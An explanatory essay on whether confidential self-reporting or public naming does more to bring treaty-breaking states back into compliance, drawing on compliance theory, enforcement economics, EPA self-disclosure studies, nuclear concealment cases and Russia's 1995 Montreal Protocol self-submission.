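# Confidential self-reporting versus public naming of states that break treaties

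## What confidential self-reporting and public naming are

In confidential self-reporting, a state that has broken a treaty tells a treaty body or the other parties about the breach, and the public does not hear of it. In public naming, a treaty body, a government or an organisation announces that a particular state is in breach. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about which does more to make states comply again.

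Suppose a country called Varland has joined an air pollution treaty and promised to emit no more than 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. In March its environment ministry calculates that it emitted 112,000 tonnes last year, because the filters at one large power station failed and nobody noticed for months. No other government knows. Varland must send its yearly figures in December to the treaty's secretariat, the small permanent office that administers the treaty. Until then its ministers can call the secretariat, raise the matter at a closed meeting of the parties, hold a press conference, or say nothing and then understate the figure in the report. Merrin, a country downwind, runs its own monitoring stations and may work out the figure anyway.

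### Who speaks and who hears

Who discloses Varland's breach and who is told about it can vary independently, so the same 12,000 tonnes can be disclosed in nine ways. Confidential self-reporting and public naming are two of them.

| Who speaks | The secretariat hears | The parties hear, in closed session | The public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varland, the violator | The ministry writes in with the true figure and asks for help | Varland's delegate admits the excess to the other delegations | A minister announces the figure at a press conference |
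| Merrin, another state | Merrin sends in its monitoring data and asks for an inquiry | Merrin's delegate accuses Varland behind closed doors | Merrin publishes the data and names Varland |
| The treaty body | A committee passes its doubts to the secretariat, which queries the ministry | The committee circulates a restricted finding | The committee publishes a report that names Varland |

A single dispute can fit more than one cell of the table. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. According to *On Compliance* (Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, 1993), the two governments argued over it privately for years, sometimes at the highest level, while American presidents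 listed it among alleged Soviet violations in their reports to Congress. The United States was therefore accusing the Soviet Union confidentially and naming it publicly at the same time. The Soviet government maintained that the radar tracked objects in space, but in 1989 its foreign minister made a very late public self-report by admitting the breach.

A self-report also differs from a declaration, the routine report that a treaty requires whether or not anything is wrong. If Varland just files 112,000 in its December declaration, it will reveal the breach without having self-reported it. Naming differs from shaming, which adds moral or political condemnation meant to hurt the state.

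### How a compliance committee handles a case

Many treaties have a standing compliance committee for cases like Varland's, which examines breaches and recommends help or penalties. *Compliance Committees and Recent Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2016), a study of Canada's part in negotiating and running them, records that states had agreed to create such a committee for every recent environmental treaty. The Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights to environmental information, has typical founding language. Its parties set up a committee "for the review of compliance by the Parties with their obligations". In the same decision, published by the United Nations' economic commission for Europe (UNECE, 2004), they recognised a need for rigorous reporting. Such a committee relies heavily on what the states under review choose to tell it.

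The step that opens a case is called a trigger. The state itself may open the case, which is a self-submission. Under many treaties the secretariat may open one when it finds a gap in the state's reports, and under some an NGO or a member of the public may do so. One state may also report another, but governments seem reluctant to accuse each other formally. *State to State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* counts only a handful of such reports across all the committees that allow them, and the negotiators of the Paris climate agreement deliberately left this option out.

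Usually, the secretariat then sends the file to the state and asks for an explanation. The committee reads the reply, may question the state's officials, and tries to settle what went wrong and by what date the state can correct it. It then sends recommendations to the meeting of all the parties, which normally makes the important decisions. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* describes these procedures as designed in principle to help states comply, though they can end in harsher measures such as the suspension of a party's rights. Varland therefore cannot be certain whether it will be helped or penalised, or whether its case will stay private, since a published report may follow even if the case began with a discreet letter.

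### The managerial school

Abram and Antonia Chayes strongly influenced the idea that a committee should behave like a clinic. He had been legal adviser to the State Department, and she had been under secretary of the Air Force. They argued that governments seldom set out to break a treaty, and that most apparent breaches have one of three causes.

The first cause is unclear treaty language. The GATT, the earlier world trade agreement, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised a nominally voluntary arrangement under which Japanese producers limited their own sales. Lawyers could honestly disagree about whether this broke the agreement.

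Next comes weak capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report how much of the main ozone-destroying chemicals they consumed. A group of experts looked into it and found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. (This matters for self-reporting too, because a state cannot confess to an excess that it has no means of measuring.)

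The last cause is time. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, required no cuts. In 1987 states agreed to halve consumption by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out completely by the same date. An assessment in any single year of such a process will make some states look worse than they are. The Gothenburg Protocol, a 1999 European air-pollution treaty, later gave researchers a chance to test these causes.

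As lawyers, Chayes and Chayes preferred to think of the three causes as defences. If the other parties accept the defence, there was strictly speaking no violation. By reporting its own broken filters to the secretariat, Varland would therefore be offering a defence before anyone had accused it.

The evidence that deliberate breach is rare is not very good, and the Chayeses were candid about this. They held that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically, and that a propensity to comply is a background assumption, adopted because it is useful. For the rarity of wilful violation they appealed to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and, in a footnote, to a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. The survey covered two hundred years of foreign relations, but only those of the United States, a powerful country. Keohane found just forty theoretically interesting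 cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in question.

Chayes and Chayes (1995) based a strategy on this assumption in *The New Sovereignty*. They reviewed military and economic sanctions, expulsion from treaty bodies and unilateral penalties, and concluded that treaties seldom authorise these measures and that states seldom use them even when they are authorised. Sanctions cost the sanctioning state money, need a great power to lead them, and fall so unevenly that they look illegitimate. The book instead recommends management, a continuing exchange in which states justify their conduct to one another and try to persuade those that aren't complying to do so. The earlier article also recommends technical and financial help, and better ways of settling disputes.

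### What the managerial school says about publicity

Openness was in favor in the 1990s. Foreign Policy's *End of Secrecy* (1998) described campaigners who offered transparency as the answer to everything from financial crises to arms races, against older norms of corporate privacy and national sovereignty. The Chayeses also favored openness, so the points above are not simply a case for discretion. Their book has a chapter titled *Transparency, Norms, and Strategic Interaction*, and *On Compliance* names transparency as one way to bring national policy into line with treaty rules.

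Their account of persuasion depends on it as well. A state under suspicion has to give reasons for what it did, and others then scrutinize those reasons in venues "public and private, formal and informal". This clears up the innocent cases and answers a deliberate violator's excuses one by one, until the violator must either conform or openly flout the rule. Chayes and Chayes thought that position very uncomfortable even for a powerful state, and the discomfort seems to depend on others watching.

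These two founders of the managerial school also had no objection to states using reputation to put public pressure on one another, at least where a treaty's survival was at stake. In 1989 the parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned commercial trade in ivory. Japan, a major buyer, had a legal right to opt out. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and the conference of the parties threatened not to hold its next meeting in Kyoto. Japan accepted the ban, and the head of its Environment Agency supported the decision as a way "to avoid isolation in the international community". Because the threats to Japan's trade and standing came together, we can't tell what either would have done alone.

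The narrower claim, that privacy draws out admissions, comes instead from political scientists who study secrecy in international organisations. They argue that some information is too sensitive for states to share publicly, so a body that can protect it will receive more of it. Their argument covers many kinds of sensitive information. A state's account of its own wrongdoing is a special case, because the state can usually keep quiet and will confess only if doing so looks less damaging than risking discovery.

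### The enforcement school's reply

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) named the managerial school and challenged its central inference. They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, and with little enforcement, but doubted that this shows enforcement is unimportant.

They made the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. One of its members attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She does not ask what the orchestras were playing, and an orchestra that cannot rehearse will choose easier music. Similarly, governments that cannot enforce a treaty will sign one they would have kept anyway, so its compliance record will be excellent.

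The missing variable is what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation: how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. As depth grows, so does the reward for cheating while others comply. Let *g* be what a state gains from one period of cheating, *c* what it then loses in each period of punishment, and δ the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. A punishment of *T* periods deters the state if

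*g* ≤ *c*(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

In their worked example, δ is 0.95, so two periods of punishment can outweigh a gain of about 1.85*c*, and permanent punishment can outweigh a gain of 19*c*. Both countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, while permanent punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 per cent. These figures depend on utility functions chosen for illustration, but deeper cuts need longer punishment whenever the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty.

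Many real treaties look like this. The first strategic arms agreement between Washington and Moscow froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side already had or was building, and the second would have let total warheads grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. START is the awkward case, because it cut warheads by 40 per cent with no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet collapse had changed what both sides wanted, so the treaty was shallower than it appears. They may be right, but a critic could fairly object that the same kind of reply could be made about any deep treaty that succeeds.

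The two schools sometimes read the same case in opposite ways. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with poor results. They then required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and nearly all did. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors can easily see a tank. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the visible equipment and the penalty were introduced together, the tanker record alone is not enough to separate their effects.

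Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement across a set of environmental agreements. That fits the theory, but a correlation cannot show that enforcement made the deep agreements possible. He also defines enforcement broadly, as anything that offsets the gain from a breach, including a loss of reputation that shuts a state out of later agreements. On this view, public naming is a punishment like any other, and it works only if the named state loses more from it than it gained from the breach.

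Exposing a violation may achieve little if no penalty follows. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan built the cruiser *Atago* a fifth larger than it had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly even to those its officials knew of or suspected. Downs and colleagues conclude that transparency matters mainly through the reaction it provokes. Their argument also limits what one can learn from a case like Varland's. A ministry with broken filters and a modest overshoot loses little by reporting itself. Self-reporting would work very well in a treaty full of such members, but that would not show that a state with a great deal to gain from cheating would do the same.

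Two claims still need testing, and neither school has established either one. The first is that privacy leads states to disclose their breaches more fully and accurately. Testing it means comparing what states say in private with what they say in public, and both with what they did. The second is that publicity changes states' conduct. Testing that means comparing publicly named states with similar states that nobody named.

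## When a violator gains by confessing: the theory

In March, only Varland's ministers know that the country emitted 12,000 tonnes too much. Economists who study law enforcement have worked out when an offender in that position should turn itself in. Their reasoning applies fairly well to treaties, if one allows for treaty bodies having far weaker powers than a police force or a tax office.

### The cost of silence and the cost of confession

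Suppose the ministers say nothing. Let *p* be the chance that somebody detects the breach, *F* the penalty that would follow, and *S* the loss of reputation and goodwill from public exposure. The expected loss from silence is *p*(*F* + *S*).

A confession brings a reduced penalty, *r*. It also brings some chance, *q*, that the public finds out, because an official leaks the letter or the treaty body publishes it, and exposure then costs *S* as before. Against this the state can set the help it receives, *h*, perhaps money for new filters. Varland gains by confessing when confession costs no more than silence:

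*r* + *qS* − *h* ≤ *p*(*F* + *S*).

Suppose the penalty is 100, the harm from exposure 50, the reduced penalty 5, the help 4 and the chance of detection 0.1. Varland's expected loss from staying silent is then 15. If it confesses confidentially, with a one-in-ten chance of a leak, its expected loss is 6, so it should confess. If the confession would be public, *q* is 1 and the expected loss is 51, so Varland should keep quiet. With the other values unchanged, confession is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is at least 0.04 when the confession is confidential and 0.34 when it is public.

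Confidentiality can therefore replace much of a treaty body's monitoring, but not all of it. A body that lacks the resources to catch a third of violators could get the same confessions by catching one in twenty-five and keeping the confessions confidential. But even if nothing leaked, confessing would still bring the reduced penalty of 1, so ministers who were sure of escaping detection would stay silent unless the body offered help worth at least that much. A body that offered too much help in return for confessions would give states a reason to break the treaty.

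The harm from exposure appears on both sides of the inequality, so harsher publicity pushes a state towards confessing only if a confession is less likely to become public than an unconfessed breach. In the example both chances are 0.1, so a state loses 9 less by confessing than by staying silent, however much exposure hurts. If the treaty body halves the risk of a leak, public naming and confidential self-reporting can work together, because harsher publicity for the states it catches will start to push others towards confessing.

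Many treaties have no formal penalty to reduce. If *F* and *r* are both zero, a violator gains from confessing confidentially once the chance of detection reaches 0.02, but from confessing publicly only once it reaches 0.92. On this reasoning, confidentiality matters most in treaties with few other rewards or penalties.

### Why leniency need not weaken a rule

The core of this calculation comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Their model does not include leaks, publicity or help. An offender who stays silent faces a sanction *s* with probability *p*, and one who reports receives a sanction *r* for certain, so the offender reports if and only if *r* ≤ *ps*. They knew of only one other analysis of self-reporting in the law enforcement literature, a 1993 article by Arun Malik on pollution.

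Kaplow and Shavell showed that an authority can treat offenders who confess leniently without rewarding wrongdoing. Suppose it examines one firm in ten and fines offenders 100. A firm that considers breaking the rule then expects to pay 10 on average. If the authority charges confessing firms exactly 10, breaking the rule costs the same as before, so the same firms will break it. But the authority no longer has to examine the firms that confess. If 200 of 1,000 firms break the rule and confess, it examines 80 firms instead of 100. Offenders who dislike risk are also better off, since they pay 10 for certain instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of paying 100.

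Self-reporting may also save money on sanctions, which the Chayeses complain are expensive for the states that impose them. Kaplow and Shavell considered imprisonment, which is costly for society. If the threat of prison induces offenders to confess and pay a fine, society can deter crime while imprisoning fewer people. Treaty members could in principle use the threat of trade sanctions in the same way and seldom have to impose them, although the threat still has to be credible.

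The model also implies that the discount for confessing should be large when the offender had little chance of being caught and small when the police already hold the evidence. Varland should therefore get better terms in March than after Merrin's monitoring stations have published their readings. When breaches vary in seriousness, Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme continues to investigate offenders who confess to lesser ones, because otherwise a serious offender would confess to something trivial and escape further scrutiny.

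In the model, everyone who breaks the rule confesses, which does not happen in practice. Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations: the discount may be too small, offenders may underestimate the risk or not know that they have broken a rule, and some may know that they in particular are unlikely to be caught. The developing countries that could not measure their ozone-destroying chemicals fit the second explanation. A closed state with a secret laboratory fits the third, and leniency will do little to make such a state confess.

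A state is also made up of many people. Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, modelled firms in which an employee does the harm and the employer decides whether to prevent or tolerate it. They found that an employee who reports should go free, at least if he is indifferent to risk, but that his employer should receive only a partial amnesty. The employer then has a reason to encourage reports and still has a reason to prevent the harm. A government is roughly in the employer's position when a power company or a military laboratory breaks a treaty. Angelucci and Han add, citing a 1999 article by Innes, that the case for self-reporting is stronger if an early report makes an accident less likely.

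### When the breach is still going on

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the offender has already received the gain from the violation before deciding whether to confess. In many treaty breaches, the violator is still gaining. Varland saves money every month it leaves its filters broken, and confessing would end that saving.

Let *B* be what the state would gain by carrying on. A state that confesses gives up all of it, while a silent one loses it only if caught. The condition becomes

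*r* + *qS* − *h* + *B* ≤ *p*(*F* + *S* + *B*).

With the earlier numbers and a detection chance of 0.1, a violator now gains by confessing confidentially only if *B* is no more than 10. If *B* is 40, the chance of detection must reach 0.24, six times the original threshold. As the gain from cheating grows, the detection chance needed to draw a confession approaches certainty. Confidentiality is therefore least likely to draw confessions from the states with the most to gain from cheating, which is a version of Downs and colleagues' point about deep treaties. Under a military treaty, these states may also stay silent because a confession can show rivals what they are able to build.

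The length of a breach has the opposite effect, because a longer breach gives monitors more chances to find it. A detection chance of 0.1 a year becomes about 0.41 over five years. A government that expects to be in office for all five years should take the larger figure seriously, but one that faces an election soon may not.

### American firms that reported themselves

Governments rarely publish the data needed to test the inequality on states, but the United States has run something close to an experiment on companies. Its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the Audit Policy in 1995. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the agency reduces or waives civil penalties when a facility finds a violation through its own documented audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days. In 2005 about 1,500 facilities disclosed violations. That year the EPA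 inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities it regulated, so an average facility had roughly a 2 per cent chance of a visit.

Using data on the policy, Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. An earlier version of the study, *Turning Themselves In*, also looked at state laws. It found some evidence that legal immunity encouraged disclosure, but no evidence that a privilege keeping audit documents out of court did. The second result casts doubt on the idea that secrecy alone draws out confessions, although keeping documents out of court is different from keeping a confession from the press.

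*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that had not used it but that regulators had caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. This choice of comparison group probably explains some of the disagreement. Regulators had to look at a company to catch it, so the comparison group had presumably received more than its share of inspections, which would hide a real effect. *Should you turn yourself in?*, which used hazardous waste records, found, as Short and Toffel did, that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. On balance, the evidence suggests that firms confess when they fear being caught.

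Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that over 90 per cent of the violations firms disclosed were failures of reporting and record-keeping. The policy's terms help to explain this. A firm must correct the problem promptly, and leniency does not cover the part of the fine that recovers the money it saved by breaking the rule. Confessing is therefore a better bargain for a firm with a missing form than for one with a large *B*.

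Pfaff and Sanchirico also wondered whether firms disclose small faults to distract inspectors from large ones. *Should you turn yourself in?* found that facilities which reported themselves were less likely to be inspected afterwards. But Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms which disclosed and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators therefore seem to have been mostly right to inspect these firms less.

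These results come from firms regulated by an agency that can enter a plant and fine its owner. Few treaty bodies can do either, so the effect of inspections on American firms is more useful for identifying what treaties lack than for predicting their results.

### Who supplies the chance of detection

The inequality takes *p* as given, but detection depends on someone having the motive and the means to monitor. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) distinguishes four kinds of monitoring, based on whether governments want to protect the victims of a breach and whether those victims can easily tell that a breach has harmed them and who committed it.

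| | Victims can easily detect the breach | Victims cannot easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments want to protect the victims** | Victims detect it and their governments complain, as in world trade | The treaty organisation monitors, as with nuclear weapons and International Monetary Fund loans |
| **Governments do not want to protect them** | Victims detect it and NGOs publicise it, as with human rights | NGOs both detect and publicise it, as in many environmental treaties |

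An exporter soon notices when a foreign government blocks its goods, and can usually persuade its own government to complain. But nobody feels the effect of a secret nuclear weapons programme until a test, so states pay the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect declared sites under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under human rights treaties, the violator is usually the victims' own government, which does not want to report itself. A 1992 United Nations survey of 164 parties to the major human rights conventions found that almost all were behind with at least one report.

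Outside scrutiny seems to improve official reports too, because governments that expect to be contradicted have less reason to distort the facts. The UN Human Rights Committee found Japan's first report, in 1980, vague. In 1987 twelve Japanese NGOs obtained the second report before the government submitted it, and published counter-reports. Dai also points to the International Labour Organization, where workers and employers sit alongside governments on the committee that examines reports. The organization's reporting record is among the best of any treaty body.

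Varland's case does not fit neatly into any one category. Merrin's government would like to protect its forests from sulphur, but it also has power stations of its own and may not want a precedent for strict enforcement. If it stays quiet, exposing the breach is left to NGOs. Dai observes that many NGOs depend on membership fees and attract members through the publicity they get from exposing breaches. A treaty body could therefore keep too much confidential. If NGOs could never publish what they found, they would have less reason to look, so *p* would fall and violators would have less incentive to confess in private.

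### When publicity spreads breaches

Dai holds that virtually every way of securing compliance needs information about breaches. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, do not dispute this, but they argue that spreading the information can lead to more breaches through two mechanisms. The first is pessimism, in which a state that learns how many others break a rule concludes that breaking it carries little stigma. The second is threat, in which a state that learns of a neighbour's breach feels endangered and breaks the rule in self-defence. Sociologists had noticed something like pessimism decades earlier in ordinary social life, where people obey many norms partly because they do not know how often others ignore them.

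Carnegie and Carson model the argument as a game with three players. One state may break the rule. A second, the enforcer, can see whether it has done so and must decide whether to tell. The third, an onlooker, sees only what the enforcer reveals and then chooses whether to break the rule as well. The enforcer should publicise the breach if it can force the violator to back down, because the onlooker will see the rule restored, or if the onlooker would comply anyway. It should hide the breach only when the violator will not back down and the onlooker would follow the violator's example.

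Carnegie and Carson's formal model supports only half of their verbal argument. It assumes that a state's extra benefit from complying does not depend on how many others comply, so an onlooker in the model reacts to a breach only to defend itself. The other half, that onlookers also react out of pessimism about others' compliance, has to rest on the historical evidence.

That evidence comes from declassified American documents on thirteen cases of states seeking nuclear weapons. In five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990), American officials thought the programme was hard to reverse and likely to prompt other programmes, and they hid what they knew. In the other eight, at least one of those conditions was missing, and officials shared what they knew.

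Israel is the clearest case. By 1969 the US government had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought that no Israeli prime minister could give it up. Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection (the threat mechanism). State Department officials also predicted in a paper that other capable countries would become less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is closer to the pessimism mechanism. Kissinger wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." In September Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep the programme hidden.

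American officials identified South Korea's programme in 1975, and it too alarmed them because of how Japan and North Korea might react. But South Korea depended on American loans, arms and protection. Washington threatened all three, and South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. In Brazil's case, by contrast, officials doubted that pressure would work, but they saw only a mild rivalry between Brazil and Argentina and so had little reason to conceal anything.

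The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed, but not that they were right, since nobody knows what Egypt would have done if the United States had announced Israel's arsenal in 1969. The cases also involve only one enforcer, the United States, and one field, nuclear weapons, which frighten neighbouring states more than sulphur emissions do. Carnegie and Carson left out Iran because the case was still unresolved, Yugoslavia because key documents remain classified, and Syria because the United States had no informational advantage there.

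Two of their definitions matter for treaty-breaking. First, a violator is any state that pursued a nuclear weapon, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, whether or not it had joined the treaty. Of the five states whose programmes the United States hid, only Iraq had joined at the time. Second, publicity includes private warnings to other governments and authorised leaks. Much of what they count as publicity about South Korea was quiet talks with its nuclear suppliers, so its retreat is not clear evidence that public naming works.

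Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that concealment has a drawback. States that know an enforcer sometimes hides breaches may suspect secret programmes where none exist and arm themselves in response. When the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme became known after the 1991 Gulf War, governments strengthened the IAEA's powers, perhaps partly because they no longer trusted Washington to tell them about breaches. A secretariat that keeps confessions private faces a similar problem. If Merrin knows that Varland could have confessed in secret, it can no longer infer from the secretariat's silence that Varland is keeping its promise.

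## States that reported themselves to environmental treaty committees

Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that confesses to a breach can keep some of the details confidential but seldom the breach itself. The protocol's members settled the final rules in 1992, and the text is in UNEP's *Annex IV*. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which provides the protocol's secretariat.)

### The route in paragraph 4

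Any party can use paragraph 4 if it concludes that it cannot comply fully "despite having made its best, bona fide efforts". The party writes to the secretariat to explain what it thinks caused the problem. It does not have to supply supporting evidence, although a state that accuses another must. The secretariat passes the letter to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten states that the members elect for two-year terms.

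A state that reports itself may join the committee's discussion but may not help write the recommendations. The committee can gather information in the state's territory only if the state invites it. It looks for an "amicable solution" and reports to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides what to do. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, lists the measures the Meeting can take: technical and financial help, cautions, and the suspension of rights under the protocol, including rights to trade.

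Under the Montreal Protocol, a state reports its own non-compliance by writing to the Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi. The Implementation Committee meets in private, but anyone may request its report, which omits only information that a state supplied in confidence. A self-submission therefore normally leads to a public document that names the state. Paragraph 4 of the non-compliance procedure covers states that cannot comply fully despite genuine efforts, so a government that never tried to comply cannot honestly use it. The managerial school considers the kind of breach that paragraph 4 covers typical.

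### Russia's statement of 1995

No state reported itself to the Montreal Protocol committee in the committee's first five years, and no state formally accused another. The first submissions came in 1995 and concerned Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland, according to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*.

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to end almost all consumption of CFCs and two other groups of ozone-destroying chemicals by 1 January 1996. The Soviet Union had joined in 1988 as an industrialised country, so it was not eligible for money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays for cuts in developing countries. Russia ratified a stricter version of the protocol within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution. Its output of these chemicals then fell steeply, but Russia attributed the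 fall to economic collapse, not to any change in its factories' methods.

In October 1994 Russia warned the other parties that it might miss the deadline. In May 1995 it made a statement to a working group on behalf of all five countries, and on 26 May its prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, sent a letter to UNEP. The five countries wanted a five-year grace period and had planned to ask the Meeting of the Parties for it directly.

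The committee, not Russia, described the two documents as a self-submission. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995) records that at the committee's meeting on 25 August the president told members that the statement and the letter together counted as a submission under paragraph 4. He also pointed out that Russia alone among the five had not reported its data. Russia, which had a seat on the committee at the time, accepted the classification and kept attending.

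Six days later the committee considered the other four countries one at a time. Poland needed a small quantity of one CFC to service old refrigerators and hoped to buy it recycled. Bulgaria presented what it called worst-case estimates. A technical adviser said that the amounts for servicing refrigerators looked very high, and the Bulgarian delegate replied that foreign aid would bring them down. The committee put off the Polish and Bulgarian cases until 1996, according to UNEP's report of the meeting. The committee asked Belarus and Ukraine for a schedule for returning to compliance.

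By late November Russia had produced a plan. It included production figures but not enough information about consumption, recycling or exports, and Russia asked for a four-year grace period. The president answered that neither the committee nor the Meeting of the Parties could formally grant one to a single country. According to UNEP's report of those sessions, Russia accepted the first seven paragraphs of the draft decision but rejected the ones on trade and on the conditions for aid.

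The parties adopted the decision in December anyway. Russia demanded a vote, and the secretariat replied that by past practice a single objection did not prevent a consensus. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* contains the terms:

- Russia could go on exporting the chemicals to certain former Soviet states, provided that it stopped them from reselling to other parties.
- It had to report every year on its progress and its trade.
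- If a question arose about its reports or its conduct, aid would depend on Russia settling the matter with the committee.

The wording on exports was so loose that Werksman doubted whether it banned anything. The parties also avoided setting a new deadline. Instead, they recorded that they expected Russia to be in breach the following year and recommended that donors consider helping it.

Russia broke the Montreal Protocol in 1996, as expected. It consumed 13,955 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the harm each does to ozone, when it should have consumed almost none. Two years later, in UNEP's *Decision X/26*, the parties agreed to treat Russia like a member in good standing as long as it kept to its schedule, and to consider cutting off its supplies and its trade if it did not. Russia promised to end production of the main CFCs and halons by June 2000.

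Donors then paid to close Russia's CFC factories. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories* put Russia's production capacity at almost half of the world's. The Global Environment Facility supplied much of the money, and its evaluation office (GEF IEO) later concluded that the grants had contributed to phasing out nearly 29,000 tonnes of that capacity.

It is hard to say how much of this success was due to Russia's self-report. According to the World Bank, Russian production fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, and the economic collapse accounts for a good part of that. Russia's own plan allowed it to make 28,000 tonnes of the main CFCs in 1996, and it made 16,770. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that high compliance can reflect easy targets. Closing the factories for good, so that they could not restart if the economy recovered, was harder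 and depended on donors' money.

### Whether Russia had a choice

Victor calls the five cases examples of self-accusation but adds that none was entirely voluntary, mainly because money was at stake. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, had set aside grants for these countries. But it wanted the committee and the Meeting of the Parties to endorse the plans of Russia, Belarus and Ukraine before it would approve further projects there.

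The dates support him. According to the World Bank, the GEF formally opened its ozone programme in 1995 for former communist countries whose plans the protocol's parties had endorsed. At the start of May that year, the GEF's governing council accepted the first Russian projects on the understanding that Russia would present its phase-out programme to the Meeting of the Parties. Russia made its joint statement the same month.

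Money probably explains how far Russia cooperated better than why it reported itself. Russia had given its first warning seven months earlier, when it mainly wanted a later deadline. When the committee asked for its basic data, Russia explained why they were missing but did not supply them, even though the committee said it would accept estimates. Russia supplied the full figures only after the committee made them a condition of approving its plan.

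Russia also had little chance of hiding a missed deadline. It was the region's only producer of these chemicals and the main supplier to at least twenty countries, so its customers would have noticed whether the factories stopped. In the inequality from the theory of self-reporting, both the chance of detection, *p*, and the chance that a confession becomes public, *q*, were then close to 1. With both equal to 1, the harm from exposure and the gain from carrying on cancel out, which leaves

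*r* − *h* ≤ *F*.

A state gains by reporting itself whenever the penalty it faces after reporting, minus the help it receives, is no greater than the penalty for staying silent. The offer of Global Environment Facility grants made Russia's choice fairly easy. Werksman also expected the grants to outweigh the cost of the trade restrictions.

Victor reports that many observers privately doubted Russia's figures and that nobody had an independent way to check them. Some believed Russia was already breaking the ban on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and supplying a black market in CFCs. Werksman cites a report that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the Union's entire permitted production for that year. In its submission, Russia admitted none of this. It gave notice of a future breach that everyone expected, and the data it supplied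 showed it in compliance up to the end of 1995.

### Who opens cases

Other environmental treaties give different people the right to start a case. All six in the table let a state report itself.

| Treaty | Another state | A treaty body | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Yes | The secretariat, when it prepares its data report | No |
| Basel Convention (hazardous waste) | Yes, if directly involved | The secretariat, over reporting duties | No |
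| Aarhus Convention (environmental information) | Yes | The secretariat | Yes |
| Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | Yes | Expert teams that review national reports | No |
| Minamata Convention (mercury) | No | The committee, from national reports or at the parties' request | No |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | No | The committee, mainly when a required document is missing | No |

The public brings nearly all the cases under treaties that allow it to complain. The Aarhus committee has received well over 150 complaints from individuals and NGOs, and only a few submissions from governments. Expert reviewers opened all eight cases that the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch took up between 2008 and 2012, starting with Greece and Canada. Article 15 of the Paris Agreement created a committee that must act on its own initiative if a state fails to submit its climate plan. The committee may examine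 persistent inconsistencies in a state's reports only with that state's consent.

Up to the end of 1995, the Montreal committee received five formal self-submissions, which it had split from one joint statement, and none from another state or from the secretariat. Who raised a case informally depended on the subject. The secretariat raised nearly all the cases of missing data, because it could see which reports had not arrived. In 1993 and 1994 the committee issued sixteen summonses over missing data to fourteen countries, two of which it called twice. Countries answered eleven of the summonses, and in eight cases they brought figures with them or had just sent them in. But the country concerned raised every case about cutting the chemicals themselves. Besides the five formal submissions, Lithuania asked for a five-year delay on some controls, and Romania wanted to transfer part of its production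 quota to Greek firms.

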